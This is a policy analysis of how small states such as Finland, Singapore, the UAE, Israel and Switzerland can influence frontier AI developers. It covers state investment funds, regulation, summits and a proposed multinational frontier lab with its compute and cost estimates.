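Finland's case is the most frustrating. The Finnish physicist Tuomo Suntola developed atomic layer deposition in the 1970s, and every maker of advanced chips now uses it. The Dutch company ASM International bought the Finnish specialist Microchemistry in 1999, and the American company Applied Materials bought another, Picosun, in 2022. Engineers still work on the method in Finland, much as Silo AI's staff stayed there after AMD bought the company.

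Chatham House advises governments to screen and sometimes block foreign takeovers of companies like these. It calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, a "major strategic loss". Blocking the sales of Mellanox and Picosun would have kept them in local hands, but might have limited their growth. DeepMind needed Google's computers to do much of its best-known work, and Mellanox's equipment sells so well partly because Nvidia sells it with its own chips. Israeli founders and investors would also have objected strongly to losing their buyers.

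Switzerland's valves are closer to a true chokepoint. A Swiss export ban would slow construction of new chip factories worldwide. But it would take months to affect any AI developer and would hurt friendly countries as well as the intended target, so Switzerland has little reason to try it except in an extreme dispute.

### State funds as shareholders

Singapore and the Gulf states have invested heavily in frontier developers. GIC (2026), one of Singapore's two large state investors, announced in February 2026 that it had led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round with the investment firm Coatue. It also co-led a $65 billion round in May, and Temasek, the other state investor, took part.

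Abu Dhabi's MGX has spread its money more widely. *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that MGX took part in xAI's $20 billion round in January, then co-led Anthropic's round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. MGX then closed a $49 billion fund for AI companies. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI was negotiating with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock for another $30 billion.

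Caproasia lists the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) among Anthropic's investors. Ma notes in *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* that QIA also holds earlier positions in xAI and the data company Databricks.

| Fund | State | Frontier developers it has backed | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | About 1 per cent, for more than $4.5 billion |
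| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | Not public |
| MGX | UAE | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Not public, but probably over 1 per cent of Anthropic |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | Not public |

GIC's figure comes from The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). The estimate for MGX is based on its reported $20 billion gain from Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion at the end of that day, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). If MGX's gain was measured at that price, it must own more than 1.1 per cent of the company.

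These shares carry almost no power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the company's October filing, which divides its stock into five classes:

- **Class A**, the only class on sale to the public, carries one vote per share, but all Class A shares together have at most 49.9 per cent of the vote.
- **Class F** is a single share that the seven founders hold through a company. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything.
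- **Class T** is also a single share. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds it and uses it to elect a majority of the board.
- **Class N**, which mostly belongs to business partners such as Amazon and Google, has no vote except where the law requires one.

Lichtenberg does not describe the remaining class, E, in the same detail. If GIC's 1 per cent is all Class A, it probably has between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the votes, depending on how many of Anthropic's shares are Class N. According to the filing, Class A holders generally can't change the outcome of any vote. Their votes would count only if most of the founders failed to agree, because the founders' votes would then follow the split among Class A holders. Even then, GIC would be one small shareholder among thousands.

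A larger stake would not give a small state much more influence. According to Fortune (2026), Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in mid-2026, and its contract caps its stake at 15 per cent. Google matters to Anthropic mainly because it supplies chips and data centres. Investing early seems to count for more than investing a lot. Spark Capital invested $75 million in 2023 and was the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board, while GIC later invested sixty times as much without any known seat. OpenAI's investors can't choose its directors either, because a non-profit foundation appoints them.

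Investors can have influence without votes, since a developer that expects to need more money may try to please them. In a 2025 memo that leaked to *Wired*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf after earlier reluctance, and acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give such backers soft power. Gulf money therefore changed where Anthropic raised funds, but there is no public evidence that MGX or QIA has changed how it trains or releases a model. The sums are also small next to the company's needs. GIC's investment would cover about six weeks of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

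The shares did not protect Singapore's access either. In June 2026, weeks after GIC co-led the May round, Singapore and everyone else lost access to Anthropic's newest models. The American rule that restricted chip exports to Singapore took effect on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

The shares have done very well as investments, though. GIC's stake was worth about $17 billion after the first day of trading, nearly four times what it had paid. Chong (2026), in *‘IPO and beyond’*, reports that the head of its technology group said GIC would stay invested after the listing. The $17 billion would pay for the computing needed to stay within a year of the frontier for five to ten years at 2026 prices, but for only two or three years if costs keep growing as they have. Owning shares also gives a country some protection if AI makes its companies and workers less valuable, as long as the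 developers it has backed do well.

### Rules that bind developers, and rules that don't

Small states have written many rules about general-purpose AI, but few of them bind its developers. Schwab and colleagues found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models, avoid prohibited uses and report serious incidents.

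| Jurisdiction | Binding rules on general-purpose AI | Public body that tests models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, including Finland | In all four areas | AI Office, with power to act on its findings |
| Singapore | Three laws, none of which makes a developer assess, test or report on a model | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| UAE | Two conditional bans in one Dubai free zone | None found |
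| Israel | None | None found |
| Switzerland | None | Yes, without enforcement powers |

Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in EU law and the other in South Korean law, although the study's summary mentions only the EU provision. Ninety of the 136 allow companies to do their own testing.

Non-binding guidance can work when it comes from an authority that companies already have to deal with. Banks usually follow a financial supervisor's guidance because the supervisor will ask about it at the next inspection. An expert on Chile told the researchers that companies there resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but that chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. Singapore's financial regulator could probably have a similar effect on how banks use AI. Banks might then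 demand better documentation from OpenAI or Google, but it is hard to find a case in which such pressure has changed a frontier model.

### Finland's voice in the EU

EU law does pass the test. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, which commits them to assess the risks of their most capable models and report to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign, and had already stopped licensing its image-capable Llama models to people and companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. This restriction is also a documented change in how a developer released a model, though Europeans gained nothing from it.

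How much the EU changes models sold elsewhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, which costs little compared with training. Others reply that the safety measures in the code apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost more than following the code worldwide. The second argument is more convincing for tests of dangerous abilities, which a developer has to run on the model anyway, than for reporting duties.

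Finland has a small say in these decisions. It has about 1.2 per cent of the EU's population, which helps determine the weight of its vote among member governments, and 15 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament. In 2020 it joined thirteen other governments in a paper that urged the Commission to rely on voluntary measures for much of AI. The EU instead adopted a binding law, but one that regulates most uses of AI lightly, as those governments had wanted. RSIS describes the Nordic countries as supporting the Act while pressing for rules closer to their own preferences.

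Henna Virkkunen, a Finn, is the European commissioner in charge of technology policy, including the AI Office. Her post probably makes it easier for Finnish companies and officials to be heard, but it doesn't give Helsinki control over enforcement, because EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from their governments.

### What Ireland's regulator did

Ireland, which has about 5.4 million people and is not one of the five states, is the clearest example of a small state changing how a frontier developer trains its models. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to wait, and Meta paused the plan for nearly a year. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it followed the regulator's recommendations by giving users more notice and an easier way to object.

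In August 2024 the commission also took the social network X to Ireland's High Court for using Europeans' posts to train Grok, the model made by its sister company xAI. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August, and a month later it made the promise permanent.

Ireland could do this because technology companies had put their European offices there. Under EU privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead on complaints about it. Meta, X and Google have their European headquarters in Dublin, and OpenAI and Anthropic handle European users' data through Irish companies. RSIS attributes Ireland's success in attracting American technology firms to low taxes, a pro-business government, capital and skilled workers.

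The effect was narrow because privacy law covers only personal data, a small part of what a frontier model learns from, and Meta kept training on other text in the meantime. The regulator had also faced complaints from an Austrian campaign group, so Ireland did not act entirely on its own initiative. Still, a government agency in a small country changed what data two frontier developers trained their models on, which the other countries' frameworks and summits have not clearly done.

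It worked because the regulator applied a law covering about 450 million people, a market no developer wants to lose. Finland could gain the same role only if a developer moved its European base there. Singapore has attracted many regional headquarters, but Southeast Asia has no shared law that would let Singapore's regulators act for the whole region. The region's joint guide to AI governance is voluntary.

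### Singapore as a meeting place

Singapore has put most of its effort into research and cooperation between governments. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 AI safety researchers, including people from American developers and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the field into three parts: assessing an AI system's risks, building systems that behave reliably, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The Consensus suggests that rival companies and countries can share some safety research without giving up a competitive advantage, much as aircraft makers share information about accidents.

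The document deals with research and leaves policy to governments, so it places no requirements on developers. This probably made it easier for American and Chinese scientists to agree. It may also have steered some research money towards neglected problems, but no developer is known to have changed a model because of it.

Singapore also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine national governments and the European Union formally launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A small multilingual country is well placed to do this kind of testing. Developers can use the results to fix their models, but the network cannot require them to.

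The network also isn't neutral ground, because China isn't a member. The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American institute did in 2025. The United States, which has more frontier developers than any other member, seems to have influenced the network more than the network has influenced those developers.

Singapore and Rwanda wrote the *AI Playbook for Small States* for other governments. They worked through the 108-member Forum of Small States and presented the playbook at the United Nations in September 2024. Yew and colleagues read it as arguing that small states gain sovereignty by forming coalitions that combine their demand and talent. Such a coalition could in principle negotiate with developers as one large customer. The playbook mainly collects members' experience with AI policy, and it has not led to any joint purchase.

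### Do neutral hosts have influence?

Optimists see small states as useful go-betweens. RSIS calls them honest brokers and notes Singapore's nickname, "Digital Switzerland". GovInsider describes Singapore as a neutral bridge, separate from both the superpowers' strategies and the EU's stricter regulation. The Singapore conference supports this view, because it was accessible to researchers who might have struggled to get visas or permission for a meeting in Washington or Beijing. Some practitioners also expect voluntary promises to gradually become shared standards that customers require.

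Sceptics reply that the obstacles have little to do with the venue. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that serious coordination can't happen while private companies hold the data on what models can do, the great powers distrust one another and no institution can enforce an agreement. On that view, only a cross-border AI crisis will change this, and only where institutions already exist to build on. Schwab and colleagues also cite Leicht's argument that countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI within their borders.

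American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. Six months later, at a meeting in Peru, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped lead to that agreement, but it required the two leaders, who could have met almost anywhere.

China and the United States are both willing to use Singapore as a meeting place, but its neutrality hasn't made either government more willing to make concessions to it. In 2026 China made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, a company that had moved to Singapore, and the United States put Singapore under new chip controls.

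Summits can change what companies do when the hosts ask for something specific. At the 2024 Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their strongest models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, and the UAE's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. Meta published its first such plan in February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, and tied it to the Seoul promise. The companies chose their own risk limits, and nobody could punish a company that broke its promise, but outsiders could now judge Meta's conduct against its published plan.

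The Paris summit went less well for its hosts, because the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Its officials will have more effect if they copy Seoul and ask developers for a few dated promises that outsiders can check. They could ask developers to publish the results of safety tests in many languages, building on work by Singapore and Japan. They will also need American companies to attend, and Washington may have as much influence over that as Switzerland does.

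## Could small states reach the frontier together?

Countries that can't afford a frontier model alone, and can't count on a foreign one, might build one jointly. The most detailed plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo whose 29 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It addresses "AI bridge powers", its term for countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up alone.

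### One bill, many users

Because training is a fixed cost, partners could split it and each pay for their own inference. If ten equal members share a $5 billion programme, each pays $500 million. An eleventh member cuts that to about $455 million without making anyone's model worse. Partners can also share experiments, which cost more than final training runs.

The partnership would have a few core sites, so not every member would host one. Countries could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and would receive licences in return. Abecassis and colleagues don't expect to match American spending. They want the partnership to bet on new algorithms and reliability, and argue that membership would give countries bargaining power even if the partnership never took the lead.

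### What the 87 researchers show

The memo says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues took the list from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" in October 2025. They counted anyone who met either condition, so a French researcher who has spent fifteen years at Google in California counts, as does a Chinese researcher in Toronto.

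The memo doesn't give the number of the 87 who live in America and would have to move, which a recruiter would need to know. "Outside the United States and China" also covers India, Russia and Iran, not all of which are likely to join. Citations favour people who wrote influential papers long ago, in any branch of machine learning, over the engineers who keep a large training run going. Still, the figure shows that American AI depends heavily on immigrants, some of whom might leave for a well-funded project nearer home.

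### Adding up the computers

The table lists the main public machines that plausible members have or have announced. It counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, the rate for Nvidia's GB300, and each of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips as 5, which is a guess. It omits private clusters and smaller public machines.

| Machines | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | Running |
| Alps, LUMI and Britain's Isambard-AI | 21,000 | Running |
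| LUMI-AI, Finland | 46,000 | Due in late 2027 |
| Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI project | 140,000 | Planned |
| South Korean government purchase of 50,000 chips | 125,000 | Arriving in stages |
| Seven EU "gigafactories" with 100,000 chips each | 1,750,000 | From about mid-2028 |
| Total | 2.1 million | |

No leading laboratory publishes its chip count, but Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea. Its compute bill of about $40 billion a year would rent 2.3 million H100s at $2 an hour, or pay for about 6 million at the typical cost of owning a data centre. The machines in the table that are already running come to 2 per cent of the lower figure.

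The planned total is a third to nine tenths of what one laboratory probably had in late 2026, and most of it will arrive a year and a half later. If the gigafactories and South Korea bought Rubin chips instead, the total would be about 4 million, slightly more than the largest American site should hold by the end of 2027.

Governments would control only part of the gigafactories' computing power. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU, instead of paying for construction, promises to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of each site's computers. The participating states must at least match that. Private investors finance the sites and sell the remaining time, and American cloud companies may be among the main customers. If the public share is a third, governments would have about 600,000 H100-equivalents. In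 three months, these could do a little more than twice the computation of Grok 4's training run, which will be three years old by then.

### The cost per member

Staying within a year of the leaders would cost an estimated $14 billion to $30 billion a year by 2028. Suppose the partners spend $20 billion a year and split it in proportion to GDP. The small club below is just the five small states. The wide coalition adds the rest of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, bringing the combined GDP to about $34 trillion.

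| Member | Yearly cost in the small club | Yearly cost in the wide coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | $2.1 billion | $180 million |
| Israel, Singapore, UAE (each) | $3.8 billion | $320 million |
| Switzerland | $6.6 billion | $550 million |
| Germany | Not a member | $2.7 billion |
| Share of GDP | 0.7 per cent | 0.06 per cent |

The small club would cost Finland almost a quarter of what it spends on all research, compared with about 2 per cent for the wide coalition.

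A model a year behind the leaders would still be worse than the free open-weight models, which are about eight months behind. By the lag formula, matching those would take 22 to 28 per cent of the leaders' research budget, or $26 billion to $64 billion a year in 2028 if costs keep growing as they have. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the wide coalition's GDP, but 0.9 to 2.2 per cent of the small club's. So the five small states would need large partners to do this usefully, and the remaining difficulty would be mostly political.

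### CERN, Airbus and ITER

Advocates usually cite three European-led projects as precedents. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Airbus makes airliners, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France.

| | CERN | Airbus | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Convention signed in 1953, first accelerator running in 1957 | Agreement in 1969, first passengers in 1974 | Agreement in 2006, research now due to start in 2034 |
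| Site | Geneva, chosen over three other cities | Assembly in Toulouse, major parts made in several countries | France, after a long deadlock with Japan |
| Cost shares | Roughly by national income | By each partner's stake, with matching shares of the work | Europe about 45 per cent, six others about 9 per cent each, mostly as components |
| Exit | Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 | Britain's government left in 1969, and British Aerospace joined in 1979 | A member that leaves still owes its share of construction, and the host can't leave |

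ITER shows the risk of dividing construction among member countries. Its members insisted on making components at home so that their own industries would learn from the work, and sections of the reactor vessel arrived with the wrong dimensions and needed long repairs. A language model would be even harder to divide among countries. The blueprint's "in-kind contributions" would carry a similar risk if each country supplied a piece of the training system. Contributing finished data sets or spare computing time would be safer.

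Small states could fund a training cluster as CERN's members fund an accelerator, by jointly paying for one expensive machine and sharing the results. But a language model is nearly worthless if it comes out two years late, whereas CERN's Large Hadron Collider could still make its discoveries after opening years late.

Airbus is therefore the closest comparison. It had to sell to airlines that could buy from Boeing, and then develop the next aircraft. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) attributes its success to having a company with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and customers with binding orders. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. Airbus also survived when a founding government withdrew, because a British company kept making the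 wings.

The comparison with Airbus makes a joint AI project look more promising than it is, for two reasons. The first Airbus model sold badly for years and then stayed in production for decades, while a language model has months to find its customers. A language model also has to compete with free alternatives, which Airbus did not.

### What exists in December 2026

No joint developer exists yet, but the EU has several schemes that could lead to one.

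The joint effort furthest along is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to select a single project. In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. The rules ask for more than 400 billion parameters, a size that the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) associates with the most advanced systems. But size is a poor guide to capability, since South Korea's A.X K1 is larger and was still probably about a year behind the frontier.

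A separate initiative aims to create a non-profit European laboratory. Its funding, location and leadership were undecided in February, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Its expert forum was due to meet for the first time in April.

Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, prefers competition. It plans to fund up to ten teams from across Europe with up to €25 million each and eliminate some after each round. Up to three would remain after two years, and SPRIND promises in *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* to help each raise up to €1 billion. Even if all three raised the full amount, their combined €3 billion would cover about a month of Anthropic's current compute bill.

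The gigafactories are the largest commitment. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven sites (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). It hopes for €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion, and a further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. That looks low, because a data centre for 100,000 GB300 chips would cost about $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt. The blueprint expected five sites by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028. That would be more than three years after the EU announced the programme, two to three times as long as companies take to build a large site.

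Canada has become the most active organiser outside the EU. On 30 October 2026 it launched an "Alliance for the Future" with the EU and joined the EuroHPC supercomputer partnership. Canadian researchers and companies will get access to JUPITER, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026).

A day earlier Canada had promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion (roughly US$1.2 billion) in the Toronto developer Cohere. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend at least C$1.7 billion on Canadian computing by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). These are ordinary conditions for public money, but if every partner set them, each country would end up with its own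 company and cluster.

Cohere is also the main example of a merger across borders. In April it agreed to combine with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a company worth about $20 billion. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls it effectively a takeover, because Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 per cent. The merger is closer to the Airbus model than anything the EU has built, since it would create one company with a product, and the German government is set to be a major customer. But Cohere's models have trailed the leading ones for years, and merging with another company that is also behind doesn't by itself close the gap.

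### Training across separate sites

If the partners can't agree on one site, they might train a single model in several places, but the chips must keep exchanging results. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each would have to send 800 gigabytes after each training step of a few seconds. A fast link of 100 gigabits a second between two countries would take 64 seconds to carry that much data, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

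In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that avoids most of the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and then the sites combine their changes. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites combine every 500 steps, a 64-second transfer adds just over 1 per cent to the training time. But the copies diverge between these exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing, especially with many sites.

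In 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. The training took about 6×10^22 operations, roughly 8,000 times fewer than Grok 4 needed. The leading companies do much larger training runs across multiple sites, but they connect those sites with dedicated fibre, which a coalition would have to build.

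*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* gives the example of a collaboration between the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol. The project will study federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. This could help hospitals or ministries that can't send records abroad, but the project is still research and doesn't yet show that governments could train a frontier model this way.

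### Objections and replies

A developer has to decide within hours whether to restart a failing training run, and a council of thirty governments can't do that. Abecassis and colleagues propose that members set the direction and let an appointed director run the project. Brookings similarly suggests that a large majority approve major spending and that specialists make the technical decisions. CERN has worked roughly like this for seventy years, so this is a good solution for daily management, but it works less well for funding because every member state must agree to the EU's long-term budget.

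Governments also compete to host. Brookings describes EU members arguing over where the computers go, whose company leads and which country gets the jobs. The blueprint proposes a few core sites, with licences and contracts for the other members. The EU has spread its sites more widely, offering up to seven. That makes agreement easier, but the largest cluster may then be a seventh of the size the same money could have bought.

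Nearly all the planned machines depend on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a footnote that their plan assumes continued access to them, and that ending the dependence would take separate investment in chipmaking. Brookings expects Washington to resist even a friendly coalition, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences. It cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, that would bar members of an American-led supply-chain pact from joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. But Brookings argues that the coalition could stockpile chips and keep its software portable, and that America also needs European, Japanese and Korean equipment and memory. A stockpile would protect members from a sudden cut-off, but it would lose value quickly.

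Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to avoid this problem by having the United States lead a joint project with its allies and private companies. Members would get chips in return for taking part. But a small state that joined to be safe from decisions in Washington would gain little.

The gap in spending is another obstacle. Five American companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026, while the gigafactory programme is worth €30 billion over several years. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since much of the American money pays for serving customers and for ordinary cloud services. Proponents also point out that DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. Even so, if present trends continue, $20 billion in 2028 would be only 7 to 22 per cent of what a leading laboratory would spend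 on research and training that year.

Brookings concludes that middle powers should concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system. It recommends that governments commit part of their ordinary purchasing to joint suppliers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and 1 per cent of that would be about €20 billion a year, twice the entire public contribution to the gigafactories. Developing AI for these sectors is probably the better use of a coalition, though it would not produce a frontier model.

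### What a small member would get

As a voting member, Finland would gain a say in how a developer tests and releases its models, which it doesn't have with OpenAI or Anthropic. Its influence would depend on the voting rules. CERN gives every member one vote, but if votes were proportional to payments, Finland would have about 0.9 per cent of them in the wide coalition. Germany and Japan are unlikely to accept one vote per member for a project that affects their industries so directly. Brookings suggests giving countries access according to what they contribute.

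A copy of the weights would probably be worth more than the vote, because nobody could withdraw it. But Finland can already download Chinese models for free, so paying $180 million a year makes most sense as insurance in case new ones stop being released, or for uses where a Chinese model is unacceptable.

A host would get construction work, experienced engineers and perhaps new companies, but it would also have to meet a large demand on its grid. It would have less control than it might expect. CERN's agreement with Switzerland makes its premises inviolable, so Swiss officials can't enter without CERN's consent, and the members of an AI project would surely ask for the same protection. The host might also pay more than the others, as Europe does for ITER.

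Small states have one advantage in a contest to host a joint laboratory. France and Germany may find it easier to accept a site in Switzerland or Finland than in each other's country. Finland already hosts the LUMI supercomputer, and Switzerland hosts CERN. But Switzerland is outside the EU, so it would have to negotiate to join an EU-funded project.
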